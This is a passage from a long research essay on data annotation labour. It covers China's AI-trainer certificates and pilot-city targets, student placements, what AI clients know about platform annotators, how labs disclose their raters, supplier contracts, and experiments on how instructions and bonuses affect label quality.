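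Annotators come under the title of AI trainer, which covers much more than annotation. The technical rules for a 2026 AI trainer contest define the trainer as a technician who collects and improves data, trains models and helps design AI systems (Shenzhen Skills Competition, 2026).

### The exam and the ladder

Chinese skill certificates have five levels, from five for a beginner to one for a senior technician. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association examines AI trainers in the city and issues their certificates, but only for levels five, four and three. Under its 2026 rules, *关于开展2026年上海市人工智能训练师项目社会化职业技能等级认定有关操作事项的通知* (2026), candidates must be at least 16 and apply on their own or through a college or training school. They take a theory paper and a practical test on the same day. The association holds the exam every month unless fewer than 30 people sign up, and anyone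 who fails one part has two years to retake it. Employers can look up certificates on a national website. The rules do not mention pay or job positions.

The time it takes to move up the skill levels depends on the trade. The Beijing Municipal Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's *北京市21个职业技能鉴定申报条件* gives the conditions for applying to be assessed in 21 other trades, including lathe operation. A lathe operator with no relevant diploma needs one year in the trade to sit level five, four more for level four, five more for level three, and four more each for levels two and one, or 18 years in total. Students about to graduate from a vocational school in the trade can go straight to level four.

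AI trainers may well move up the levels faster than lathe operators. But on the lathe operators' timetable, someone who started in February 2020 and relied on experience alone could not take the level-three exam before 2030. A student who had just finished a related course would outrank an annotator with three years' service. An annotator who left after 12 to 18 months, which Wang and colleagues found typical, would have qualified to take only the level-five exam.

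The skills tested within the occupation vary widely. Guangdong province has a separate certificate for annotation alone, and its exam specification, *人工智能数据标注专项职业能力考核规范*, is close to the everyday job. Annotation and machine learning make up 60 per cent of the theory mark, computers and networks 30 per cent, and basic statistics 10 per cent. In the practical part, candidates sort pictures of faces and cells into classes, draw boxes round pedestrians and number plates, and trace the outlines of vehicles. Contestants in Shenzhen, by contrast, have to write programs in Python, train and tune a model that detects objects, and build AI agents. Someone who has drawn boxes for three years has practised much of what the Guangdong exam tests but hardly any of what the Shenzhen contest requires.

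The Shenzhen theory syllabus also covers drawing up rules for processing training data, so on paper an AI trainer can be the person who writes the instructions. Guangdong tests whether candidates can label data to requirements that someone else has set.

### Targets in terabytes

In May 2024 the National Data Administration named seven cities to build up annotation as an industry: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. The fullest account of what they have done is *数据标注产业发展研究报告* ("Research report on the development of the data annotation industry", 2025), which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote under the Administration's guidance. Several of the cities and many annotation companies contributed, but the list of contributors includes no trade union.

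In December 2024 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, and three other agencies signed a national policy, *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025). They want the industry to grow by more than 20 per cent a year up to 2027. To "smooth talent development channels" for annotators, they plan to write or revise the occupational standards, have colleges and industry bodies certify skill levels, and get these levels recognised alongside professional qualifications. The policy has no target for jobs and no provisions on wages, hours or contracts. Its clause on rights protects those that annotation companies acquire when data are transferred.

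The city plans that CAICT summarises mainly set targets for the volume of labelled data and the value of the industry. Changsha wanted more than 2,500 terabytes of labelled data in fields such as manufacturing and health care by 2026, and related industries worth 10 billion yuan. Hefei is aiming for 3,000 terabytes and an annotation industry worth 3 billion yuan by the end of 2027. In a draft from July 2024, Haikou offered annotation companies with at least 200 seats a subsidy of 10,000 yuan a seat each year for up to two years, plus 2,000 yuan a seat towards the rent for three years. A company with 200 seats could collect 5.2 million yuan in all, regardless of what its annotators earned.

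Officials have counted the jobs. CAICT's figures come from a March 2025 meeting of the seven cities, and the later figures are from Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026).

| Seven cities | Annotators | Data labelled | Data per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 58,000 | 17,282 terabytes | 0.3 terabytes |
| Mid-2026 | About 140,000 | More than 119,000 terabytes | 0.85 terabytes |

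Employment more than doubled in little over a year, which is a real increase if both counts used the same method. Neither source specifies whether the totals include students on placements or people who work a few hours a week, or how many of the jobs moved from other cities. The volume of data grew faster, by almost seven times, possibly because software is doing more of the labelling or because the cities switched to bulkier files. An hour of video takes up far more space than thousands of court judgments, which a lawyer may need weeks to annotate, so a target in terabytes does little to encourage skilled jobs.

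The newest national plan comes closer to promising a career. The April draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) encourages skill certificates and on-the-job training and aims to "open up pathways for talent development". The same paragraph calls for a mix of full-time and part-time annotators and for graduates to find work through "flexible employment" and project collaboration. These aims are in tension, because promotion requires an employer with higher posts to fill, and people hired project by project seldom have one. The administration issued the final version in June, with the same six programmes, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026). In August it announced that 32 more cities would join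 the pilots, bringing the total to 39, as MLex reported in *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026).

### Students on placements

Many annotators start through their schools. Zhou and Chen (2023) interviewed students, teachers and managers for *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns*, published by the news site Rest of World. Vocational schools advertise annotation placements as a step towards a career. One student, Lucy, learned that nobody in her class would graduate unless everyone completed a placement. Students compared the work to an assembly line, and many earned less than the minimum wage. A researcher told Zhou and Chen about a young woman who lived in a dormitory during her placement and was not allowed to go home for six months.

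Managers at annotation firms in three regions told Rest of World that they use interns because they can pay them less and don't have to pay their social security contributions. Two of the managers said schools often took a commission, which a recruiter in Jiangsu put at up to half of the students' wages. But the owner of another firm said he found students through online job sites and paid schools nothing. A firm called Mengdong, where teachers also acted as managers, said that it paid its students and that those from rural families could work off their school fees.

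These interviews show that such arrangements existed in several places three years ago, not how common they were or are. Officials have since relied more on colleges. In their 2025 opinion *关于加强数据要素学科专业建设和数字人才队伍建设的意见*, the NDRC and other bodies want vocational colleges to consider new courses in annotation. Haikou's draft would reward colleges for sending interns to annotation companies if enough of them stay on. That condition sensibly favours placements that lead to jobs, but it doesn't help a student whose school can withhold the diploma, and it gives the school another reason to insist.

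Colleges can enter their students as a group for the Shanghai skill certificate exam. A student might then leave a bad placement with a certificate to show the next employer, but a college could also use the certificate to make the placement look like training.

### Work in poor counties

Before annotation had an official title, companies were already taking it to poor inland regions. The charitable foundation of the payment company Alipay and Alibaba's AI laboratory offered women there free labelling courses, starting in Tongren in Guizhou province, according to KrASIA's *Data labeling jobs are coming to underdeveloped regions in China*. They planned to expand to ten poor counties, and the laboratory promised at least 10 million yuan of orders a year. If annotators earned 3,000 yuan a month and all the money went on wages, that would pay for fewer than 280 full-time jobs across all ten counties.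 Local governments offered subsidies and cheap labour in return for steady employment.

The best evidence for the benefits of such jobs comes from Yang Jianghua, a sociologist at Xi'an Jiaotong University whose team studied digital employment in 19 counties. Sixth Tone reports that in one of them, Qingjian, mothers born in the 1990s make up about 70 per cent of the staff at annotation companies. Many of these women grew up without their parents, who had left to work in the cities. A job nearby lets them earn money without leaving their own children. One, named Li, pays for her daughter's dance lessons, which her husband considers frivolous.

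Yang thinks that the social effects of these jobs often outweigh the economic ones. That is a fair defence of low-paid work for people who want to stay where they are, but a job can have these social benefits, or satisfy its workers as jobs at Sama do, without offering any prospects. A level-four certificate is also most useful to workers who can take it to another employer, and a mother who chose Qingjian to stay with her children has few other employers to choose from.

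### From boxes to degrees

CAICT reports that annotation, which used to depend on large numbers of workers, increasingly depends on educated ones. Annotators used to come mostly from vocational colleges, but more of them now have a bachelor's degree and training in another field. Everyone on the team that the technology company Baidu built has a degree. Developers of language models need people who can judge whether a legal or medical answer is correct, and software increasingly does the simpler labelling. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on reasoning examples produced largely by software, and CAICT expects its methods to further reduce demand for traditional annotation.

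This makes the lower skill levels less secure. Guangdong tests people on drawing boxes around pedestrians and number plates, the kind of task that CAICT expects to shrink. The 2026 plan provides a separate system for the growing kind of work, in which officials would certify and register experts from each industry. A doctor is hired to mark a model's answers because of her medical degree, so she does not need to work up from level five. An annotator cannot gain that qualification by reaching level three.

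CAICT also puts the annual shortage of annotation engineers at more than 30 per cent, without explaining the calculation. Such a shortage should push up wages, but according to Huanqiu, Tian Shiwei, who runs the Guiyang office of a Shanghai annotation company, said part of Guizhou's appeal was its plentiful and moderately priced labour. Guizhou had just over 10,000 annotators in December 2025, and more than 53,000 people graduate there each year in subjects related to big data. Both accounts can be right if the shortage is of specialists, but in that case it would do little for annotators who draw boxes.

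### Pay, posts and instructions

There seems to be no study of whether a certificate raises an annotator's pay or leads to a better post. CAICT expects career paths to become clearer and thinks annotators could become algorithm engineers or data analysts, but gives no figures on how many have. It also urges the government and companies to offer competitive pay and clear chances of promotion, which suggests that these were not yet normal in 2025. Papangelis, Khan and colleagues compared Chinese freelancers with the staff of "crowdfarms", companies that take on platform tasks in bulk. Their study of 48 participants is a useful source on working life, but it came out in 2020, the year the occupation joined the list, so it can't show the effects of recognition.

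Researchers could fairly easily estimate how the certificate affects wages by comparing what candidates who only just passed the exam and those who only just failed earn two years later. The two groups probably differ little in other ways, and the examining bodies already have the marks.

Whether a certificate raises an annotator's pay would probably depend on how the annotator is paid. An employer with salary grades can tie a grade to a certificate. On a platform that pays a fixed price for each picture, certified annotators earn the same per picture as anyone else, unless the client reserves some tasks for them. Subcontracting makes a pay rise harder still. CAICT describes an industry in which clients order the data, platform companies plan the work and pass it on, and smaller firms supply the labour. If two companies in the chain each kept 20 per cent of what they received, 64 fen of every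 yuan would reach the firm that employs the annotators, and that firm would have to fund any pay rise from its share.

Wang and colleagues found no comparable ladder in the Indian firms, where promotion mostly stopped at quality analyst. A certificate that other employers recognised would have helped annotators there change firms and might have replaced the engineering degree as proof that an applicant could do the job, but it would not have created more posts above quality analyst.

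Rules that seven Chinese government bodies issued in July 2023 require companies that have data labelled while developing generative AI to write clear, specific and workable annotation instructions, check a sample of the labels, and train the annotators. Such a duty might have prevented the Indian team's dispute over dry grass, although the Chinese rules apply only to generative AI, not to road images for cars. They do not require companies to consult annotators about the instructions. No researcher seems to have studied whether certified trainers are listened to more than other annotators when an instruction turns out to be wrong.

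## What AI developers know about annotators and write into contracts

Clients make most of the decisions that annotators complain about, but researchers have interviewed far fewer clients than annotators. The twelve practitioners in *Whose AI Dream?* knew little about the people who labelled their road images, and an annotation firm acted as the intermediary. Platforms have no such intermediary, so clients there could find out more about their annotators.

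*The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 clients who had used platforms for AI projects, 46 of them on Mechanical Turk. Rothschild and 51 graduate students held the interviews between November 2022 and January 2023. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes on average, and each client talked the interviewers through a task they had posted. All the clients were in the United States; 38 did research, for example in university laboratories, and 14 worked on commercial products.

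The students found many of the clients through their own contacts, and the team discarded 35 of 87 interviews as unsuitable or poorly done. The clients were also describing their own conduct, so their accounts probably make it sound more careful than it was.

### Strangers on the platform

Most clients had only a vague idea of who did their tasks. Many assumed the workers were a cross-section of the public. One called them "strangers on the platform", and another had "no idea" who they were. A third corresponded regularly with a few Mechanical Turk workers who lived on disability benefits, and tended to picture the rest the same way despite knowing that these few were just the ones who wrote most.

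Clients took more interest in the workers when the data were bad, and then talked about cheats and "bad actors". They praised good data, but in 52 interviews nobody called an individual worker good. Some academics also disliked that people did the tasks for money, because they thought of annotators as volunteers in a study. Unlike a volunteer who has lost interest in the research, a freelancer who rushes may be trying to earn a reasonable hourly wage.

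Few clients knew how long their tasks took. Twelve made a rough guess, nine asked colleagues in their laboratory to try the task, and three timed a trial with platform workers. Eleven clients paid their local minimum wage, often $12 an hour, for the time they expected. Another eleven chose an amount that felt right, such as 50 cents. A client who aims to pay $12 an hour and expects a task to take five minutes offers $1 for it. If the task takes eight minutes, the annotator earns $7.50 an hour, and the client still believes it has paid the minimum wage.

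Clients mostly picked up these habits from each other. Seventeen had learned to use the platform from colleagues, 15 from online articles and nine from YouTube videos. Three had help from the company that ran the platform.

### Filters and hidden tests

Clients could not watch workers do their tasks, so they relied on what Rothschild and colleagues call proxies, signs they took as evidence of honesty or skill. A common one was the approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients had accepted. One client required a rate of at least 95 per cent, another 98 and a third 99. The number of past tasks they required ranged from 50 to 1,000.

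Small differences in these thresholds can matter a great deal. If a freelancer has done 500 tasks and a client wrongly rejects ten of them, her approval rate falls to 98 per cent, and she can no longer work for clients who require 99 per cent. To return to 99 per cent, she has to complete another 500 tasks without a rejection, working only for clients with lower thresholds.

Clients also checked the finished work. One recorded keystrokes, and others looked for people who always ticked the same option. Many hid test questions among the real ones, and one client's tests were so hard to pass that workers called their inventor an "evil genius". Another client rejected answers from anyone who finished much faster than the client's own team had in trials. This rule can reject the work of the most skilled annotators, because someone who draws boxes round objects all day will be faster than a researcher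 who has drawn a few for practice. Rothschild and colleagues do not know how often that happened.

Checks on language and origin were even cruder. One client wanted workers from Britain, Australia and the United States, posted tasks during those countries' office hours, and judged from people's writing whether they had the expected ethnic background. Other clients accepted only native English speakers, which excludes immigrants who speak the language fluently.

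Some checking is reasonable, since people do cheat on platforms. One client found it cheaper to pay much more for "Master" workers, Amazon's label for people with a long and good record, because their results were so much better. A hidden question is also fairer than the gut feeling several clients relied on. Rothschild and colleagues argue that proxies damage the datasets, but they did not examine any data. They have much stronger evidence that the checks are inconsistent, since one client would trust a worker whom another would shut out.

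None of the checks described let annotators report what they had noticed. An annotator who has labelled 2,000 street photographs may know that hardly any show a wheelchair, but the client checks only whether her labels match the expected ones.

### Doctors, farmers and wildlife patrollers

Developers were just as suspicious of people whose professions they knew, so anonymity may not explain this suspicion. *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) drew on 68 interviews with developers who were building AI for places with few resources. The developers depended on people in the field, including radiologists, health workers, farmers, wildlife patrollers, teachers and drivers, but treated these experts as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks.

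Developers had good reason to worry about data, because 92 per cent of the 53 AI practitioners in an earlier study led by Sambasivan had experienced data cascades, in which faults in the data cause compounding problems later. But the developers in the newer study blamed poor data on the experts, whom they described as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant. According to Sarkar's summary of the findings, they responded with surveillance, incentives, game-like rewards and penalties, and seldom discussed what the experts knew.

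Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling, because the task uses less of what the person knows. Suppose an app asks a farmer to photograph a sick plant and choose its disease from a list. She knows the field flooded last week and the plant has no disease, but the list has no option for that. If she picks the closest disease, the developer gets a wrong label and may conclude that she was careless.

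Workers on platforms and in the field met similar suspicion, but their circumstances were very different. A freelancer on Mechanical Turk earns more by working faster, while a health worker or patroller collects data on top of another job. *From Care Labor to Data Labor* (Goswami, 2025) describes how India's door-to-door health workers, known as ASHAs, became data collectors without agreeing to it or being able to opt out. An ASHA who fills in a form late may have been looking after a patient, and a penalty would push her to put the form first. Makers of self-driving cars seldom have to decide whether to penalise workers, because annotation firms handle discipline for them. AI laboratories pay professionals well for their judgement and let them write marking criteria, though suppliers such as Mercor still monitor their hours closely.

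The interviews record developers' opinions of the experts, and some experts may really have cut corners. Sambasivan also co-wrote *Whose AI Dream?*, so the two studies are not fully independent. But research papers show a similar pattern. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of 112 publications on machine-learning systems, found that researchers often left "expert" undefined, rarely looked for knowledge outside formal education and professional certificates, and used experts mostly for textbook knowledge, for example by having them annotate data. A farmer with thirty years' experience but no formal qualifications might not count as an expert under this approach.

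*Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines eight AI systems in use in seven countries, in areas such as health care, farming and law. Interviews with 17 developers and domain experts showed that experts had helped define what counted as a correct answer. This is good evidence that developers in medicine and farming don't have to treat experts as data collectors. However, all eight systems had reached users, so the study may have missed projects that ended early because developers fell out with the experts.

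### Annotators in research papers

Researchers who order labels usually publish a paper afterwards, where they can describe the annotators. In language technology, researchers have traditionally chosen the data and designed the annotation themselves (*Building Better*, 2024), so they should know the answers to basic questions.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* used a language model to record what 1,603 papers from the main NLP conferences disclosed about their 2,667 annotation tasks. In a test on 72 other tasks, the model matched the agreed answers 79.9 per cent of the time, while two people matched each other 79.2 per cent of the time.

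| Share of tasks for which the paper gave | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| A specific rate or sum | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Some training of annotators | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| The annotation instructions | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Annotators' country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Annotators' country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |

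The second row makes papers' reporting of pay look better than it was, because when researchers labelled their own data, the team counted the work as unpaid even if the paper did not mention money. Researchers labelled their own data more often in the later period. Among tasks that were not counted as unpaid, papers gave a specific sum for 20 per cent in the earlier period and 38 per cent in the later one. The row on training is ambiguous, since a paper may not mention training because the annotators had none or because the researchers forgot to report it.

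Papers almost always omit annotators' country of origin, which matters most for topics such as hate speech. Papers on these topics gave annotators' age, gender and similar details somewhat more often than other papers did, but their reporting overall was no better.

Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021 and has levelled off since 2022. That year the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs these conferences, introduced a checklist that asks authors about data, annotation and ethics. The team found no evidence that the checklist brought a substantial immediate gain. Authors may already have been adjusting their reporting, because another leading AI conference had introduced a similar list in 2021.

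Some of the earlier gains may also reflect a change in who did the work, since researchers can describe a few students in their own department more easily than hundreds of anonymous freelancers. The share of tasks that went to platform workers fell from 47 to 25 per cent, while researchers turned more to groups such as students and hired experts.

Papers that built a dataset described their annotators more fully than papers that used people to judge a model's output. The team chose papers by searching for words related to annotation, so the figures for the whole field are probably lower.

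### Annotators in the laboratories' reports

Companies that build chatbots used to disclose more than they do now. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It covers the raters who compare a model's answers so that developers can train it to give answers like the preferred ones.

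OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is among the most open about its annotators. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and tested whether they agreed with its own researchers. About half were Southeast Asian and 17 per cent American, three quarters were under 35, and 90 per cent had a degree. OpenAI also published the instructions it gave them. In the same year, Anthropic reported that its raters all lived in the United States and came from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and it released about 160,000 of their comparisons. Chalkidis describes the early raters in general as mostly US-based, which is true of Anthropic's but not OpenAI's.

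In 2023 Meta explained how it had tested candidate annotators for Llama 2 and reported about 1.4 million comparisons, but did not say how many annotators it used or where they came from. OpenAI has published nothing further on hiring in its reports since GPT-4. Google referred to a set of good practices and mentioned diversity, but gave no figures. Chalkidis found nothing on hiring in the documents for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. In its reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says in general terms that it uses several platforms, which are responsible for "engaging and managing" the workers.

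Chalkidis suggests several reasons why developers now disclose less about annotation. Companies want to keep their methods from competitors, and newer reports concentrate on what the models can do. The process may also have changed too little to be worth describing again. Models also now produce much of the training data, as Meta said of Llama 3, though the growth of suppliers such as Mercor suggests that the number of annotators has not fallen.

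Chalkidis calls the silence "labor obfuscation". The survey did not cover whether companies disclosed pay. It was also limited to what companies publish, and they may know far more.

### Confidentiality

Contracts help keep clients and annotators apart. The client's contract with the supplier requires secrecy, and the supplier's agreements with annotators impose the same duty on them. The supplier may also withhold the client's name, as Mercor did from Katya. The client sees finished labels and an accuracy rate, the annotator sees the instructions, and only the supplier can connect them.

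Each company between an AI developer and an annotator makes it harder for them to know about each other. BehanBox gives the example of a woman in Chittoor, a town in southern India, who works at an outsourcing centre for a Hyderabad start-up that labels data for a company in London. She may not know who the client is, and the London company may never have heard of her.

Some clients check that this secrecy is in place. Amazon's cloud business recommends annotation suppliers to its customers, and says in its promotional material that it has screened these suppliers for cybersecurity, technical controls and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no sign that the screening covers working conditions. Microsoft says it periodically reviews the suppliers it recommends, but does not make clear what it looks for.

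Clients have good reason to keep their product plans secret. A competitor that learns of an order for ten thousand chemistry questions can infer that the client's model is weak in chemistry. In June 2025 Meta announced that it was buying 49 per cent of Scale AI, which also labelled data for Google. Google soon said it would leave Scale, reportedly because it did not want Meta to learn its strategy or see its data. But the need to protect product plans does not justify stopping annotators from discussing their pay, or prevent clients from asking how much annotators earn.

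### Price pressure and new suppliers

Large clients can also change suppliers easily, since Google and Microsoft each use 15 of the 30 that Silva identified. Telus, a supplier, has warned that its clients could push for lower prices if they merge or if it loses major contracts. Silva adds that clients press suppliers with tight deadlines, but gives no example. Better evidence comes from the Indian mapping project, where the client pushed for a higher hourly target.

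In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, an annotation company whose American workers had helped train Google's chatbot. A year earlier, workers on the project had won a pay rise to $14.50 an hour. Google, which accounted for about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and its staff by at least 100, but nobody has published how many of its freelancers lost work.

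Appen lost the contract after the pay rise, but that does not prove the rise was the reason. Either way, the workers had won the rise from Appen, and nothing obliged the next supplier to match it. They would have had to seek it again from a new employer, if it hired them at all.

After Meta invested in Scale AI, the company lost several clients, including Google, which had reportedly brought in $150 million, about a fifth of its revenue. A month later, Scale AI cut 14 per cent of its workforce, 200 employees and 500 contractors. It told SOMO, Silva's organisation, that it remains independent and that no evidence links the investment to its freelancers' earnings or amount of work. Silva's account is convincing on the 700 job losses, but it contains no figures on the freelancers' earnings before and after the investment.

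Two other companies answered SOMO. Amazon pointed to its standards for suppliers, which require safe conditions and respectful treatment. Appen said it had introduced new rates that pay everyone at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI made a similar promise about minimum pay and called its low Fairwork score "overly subjective". In the replies quoted, neither Appen nor Scale AI explains whether the minimum covers unpaid waiting time. SOMO had also contacted Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but Silva quotes no reply from them.

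Some AI developers know about the general risks to data workers. Microsoft assessed the effects of its AI supply chain on human rights and identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks for these workers. Google has adopted guidelines on buying data work ethically. Neither the assessment nor the guidelines show whether the company knows what individual annotators earn on a given project.

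### Engineers' status and engineers' time

Lilly Irani, who studies technology and labour, helped build Turkopticon, a website where Mechanical Turk workers review clients. In her later paper *The Cultural Work of Microwork* (2015), she argues that the way Mechanical Turk works distances programmers from these workers. A programmer can order thousands of labels with a few lines of code, much like running software, and the answers come back as data. In her account, because programmers never deal with the workers, they can think of themselves as inventors rather than employers of a large, badly paid workforce.

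On this view, hiding annotators saves trouble and also protects engineers' status. Engineers have high status because people regard their work as creative and annotation as routine. If everyone could see how much judgement annotators contribute, the difference in status would be harder to defend, and engineers would have to share the credit and might have to answer for annotators' pay.

Rothschild's interviews fit this argument. Clients called the people they paid "users", "participants" or "workers". Only one of the 52 said "employee", to distinguish the company's own full-time annotators from people on the platform. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues observe that the AI field gives high status to work on algorithms, and that some developers present their models as neutral and blame bias on the annotators. Sarkar cites a commercial version of the argument from the researchers Mary Gray and Siddharth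 Suri, in which customers find a product more magical if they cannot see the people behind it, and investors believe that it can grow without much hiring.

A simpler explanation is that annotation firms save clients time. Without one, a client who needs 100,000 labels in a month may have to find a hundred people, train them, check their work and pay them in several currencies. Practitioners told Wang and colleagues that this was one reason they used annotation firms. Clients also moved from platforms to these firms hoping for better quality control. Companies outsource payroll and cleaning for similar reasons, and few people explain those decisions as attempts to protect professional status.

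Clients use suppliers to save time, but that does not explain why they leave out facts they already have. Papers from 2022 to 2025 omitted the number of annotators for almost a third of the tasks, although stating it takes one line. OpenAI described its raters in detail in 2022 and then stopped. Commercial secrecy could explain OpenAI's omission without any concern for status, but it is a weak explanation for university laboratories, which have few secrets to protect. Nobody seems to have tested Irani's explanation directly, for example by giving clients a free one-page description of their annotators with each delivery and counting how many read or publish it.

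## Whether annotators' conditions change the quality of the data

Clients would have a selfish reason to treat annotators better if better treatment led to better labels. There is good evidence that clear instructions improve labels, and fairly good evidence that bonuses do in tasks where more care improves the answer. Annotators who knew the purpose of their work did more of it, but it is not clear that they did it better. Practice seems to help a little. The evidence on shutting annotators out of decisions comes mostly from interviews.

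### Rules or a standard

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people to judge whether the building entrances in the same 100 photographs were barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. The participants came from Prolific, a platform that finds people for research studies, and lived in Europe or North America. About a quarter had done annotation before.

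The researchers took an idea from legal theory. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because it settles in advance which drivers are breaking it. A ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard, because somebody has to decide each time what is excessive. Rules take more work to write, and standards leave more to the person who applies them. Participants got one of three instructions at random:

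- The standard, for 101 people, was a single sentence. Wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help.
- The rules, for 104 people, allowed no steps, though a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 cm was acceptable. Ramps had to be safe, easy to use and fitted with a handrail.
- The incomplete rules, for 102 people, also banned steps but allowed a "small doorstep" where it was technically necessary. They did not mention handrails.

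Half of the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of the base pay of £4.50. They got it if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

| Instructions | Accuracy | Seconds per image | Cost per correct label, flat fee | Cost per correct label, hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 2.56 | 6.0p | 0.43p |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | Similar to full rules | 5.9p | About 0.48p |
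| Full rules | 85.6% | 2.95 | 5.3p | 0.43p |
| Full rules and bonus | 86.7% | 3.4 | Up to 8.7p | 0.82p |

Laux and colleagues describe the £4.50 sometimes as a fee for the whole study and sometimes as an hourly rate, so the table gives the cost both ways. The first three rows average the accuracy and times of people with and without the bonus, but leave the bonus out of the cost. The last row assumes that everyone earned the bonus and that, under hourly pay, it raises the wage by two-thirds, to £7.50.

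Full rules raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points. If the client pays a flat fee, they also cut the cost of a correct label by an eighth. If the client pays by the hour, the data is still better but the cost per correct label stays about the same, because people took 15 per cent longer over each image and got 14 per cent more of them right. Laux and colleagues did not measure the cost of writing the rules. If it was £500, a client paying the flat fee would recover the money after about 67,000 correct labels, which is not many for a dataset of road images.

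The bonus had a much smaller effect. Average accuracy was 80.1 per cent with it and 78.2 per cent without, and the difference was statistically significant only among people with the full rules. Those without the bonus in that group must have averaged about 84.5 per cent, so the bonus added roughly two correct labels per hundred images. At £3 a person, that is about £1.40 for each extra correct label. A carmaker might pay this to detect a pedestrian that the camera would otherwise miss, but a shop sorting photographs of shoes would not. *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025), a later commentary by the same researchers, says that AI developers have an economic incentive to invest in both pay and instructions. The experiment's figures support this much better for instructions than for pay.

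Annotators also found the rules easier to work with. Of those given the rules, 56 per cent said the instructions had helped a lot, compared with 43 per cent of those given the standard. The rules group reported trouble with an average of 14 images, compared with 18 for the standard group. Laux and colleagues cite a survey of medical image annotators in which unclear instructions were the biggest cause of problems in their daily work.

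Participants with a university education were about 3 per cent more accurate than the rest, while the rules raised accuracy by 13 per cent in the same analysis. Education was not assigned at random, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the Indian firms that required engineering degrees might have gained more from better instructions than from that requirement.

Bibal (2025) adds a smaller piece of evidence for the same conclusion. It used language models to help rewrite the guidelines for a task in which annotators mark names and similar items in text. Agreement rose from 0.593 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. That is a large gain, but it is in agreement, not accuracy.

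### Why an accuracy rate misses a bad instruction

Laux and colleagues marked every answer against the full rules, which only one group had seen. Someone with the standard could defensibly accept a ramp without a handrail, but lost a point for doing so. The groups differed most on entrances that the rules class as not barrier-free, where people with the standard were right 60 per cent of the time and people with the full rules 76 per cent. On those entrances, people with the incomplete rules, which left out the handrail, did no better than people with the standard.

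Part of the gain therefore came from telling people a definition and then testing them on it. The researchers acknowledge this objection but reply that people made mistakes even with the full rules in front of them. They also say that they took the rules from German building codes, since most of the entrances were in Germany, and that a client would not want every annotator to have a different opinion about accessibility. This is a reasonable reply if the question is how to get annotators to apply the client's definition, and managers in Buenos Aires and Sofia made the same case for uniform instructions. But neither the experiment nor an accuracy rate can show whether the definition is a good one.

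Suppose a client wants to know which entrances wheelchair users can get through, and it tells annotators to count a ramped entrance as accessible only if the ramp has a handrail. Of 100 entrances, ten have a gentle ramp with no handrail, and wheelchair users can get through all ten easily. Two annotators label the entrances without careless mistakes, one following the instructions and the other, who uses a wheelchair, judging from experience.

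| | Follows the instructions | Goes by experience |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the instructions | 100 | 90 |
| Labels that match what wheelchair users can do | 90 | 100 |

The first annotator has an accuracy rate of 100 per cent despite ten wrong labels, while the second has a rate of 90 per cent with no wrong labels. The second rate is too low for any project at Sama, where the minimum was 95 per cent. If a team lead retrains the second annotator until the rate reaches 100 per cent, the data will get worse even though the recorded accuracy has improved. The Indian annotator who objected to separating dry grass from gravel may have been in the second annotator's position.

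Extra checks do not help if the checkers use the same instructions, and hidden test questions can fail too. Two of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed warned that test items will systematically miss faults if they do not represent the whole range of the data. For example, if no test picture shows a ramp without a handrail, nobody will notice a faulty rule about such ramps. Most of the managers interviewed still aimed for high agreement among annotators because they thought outsiders would not take their data seriously without it.

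Harvey and colleagues want teams to choose a remedy based on what caused the fault. If annotators ignored the instructions, the team can retrain them. If the instructions are ambiguous, someone has to rewrite them, and if the photograph is too dark to judge, the team should process it again or drop it. An accuracy rate of 90 per cent could result from any of these causes, so it doesn't show which remedy is needed. To find a rule that is clear but wrong, the client needs to check it against something outside the instructions, such as the judgement of a wheelchair user at the door or of an annotator who is allowed to say that the rule makes no sense.

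### Pay and care

Early experiments on Mechanical Turk mostly found that higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues cite an experiment by Mason and Watts with this result and several others in which higher pay did not raise performance. They suspected that the effect of pay depended on the task, since more money can't improve work on a task so easy that people already do it well for very little.

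They tested this on four tasks. Each had a base payment of 50 cents, and some people could earn another dollar if their work was good enough. The last column of the table comes from people who had no bonus.

| Task | People | Effect of the quality bonus | Did people who spent longer do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 20 spelling mistakes in an article | 1,000 | 1.3 more mistakes found | Yes |
| Spot differences between pairs of images | 800 | More correct answers | Yes |
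| Copy out handwriting | 220 | No significant effect | No |
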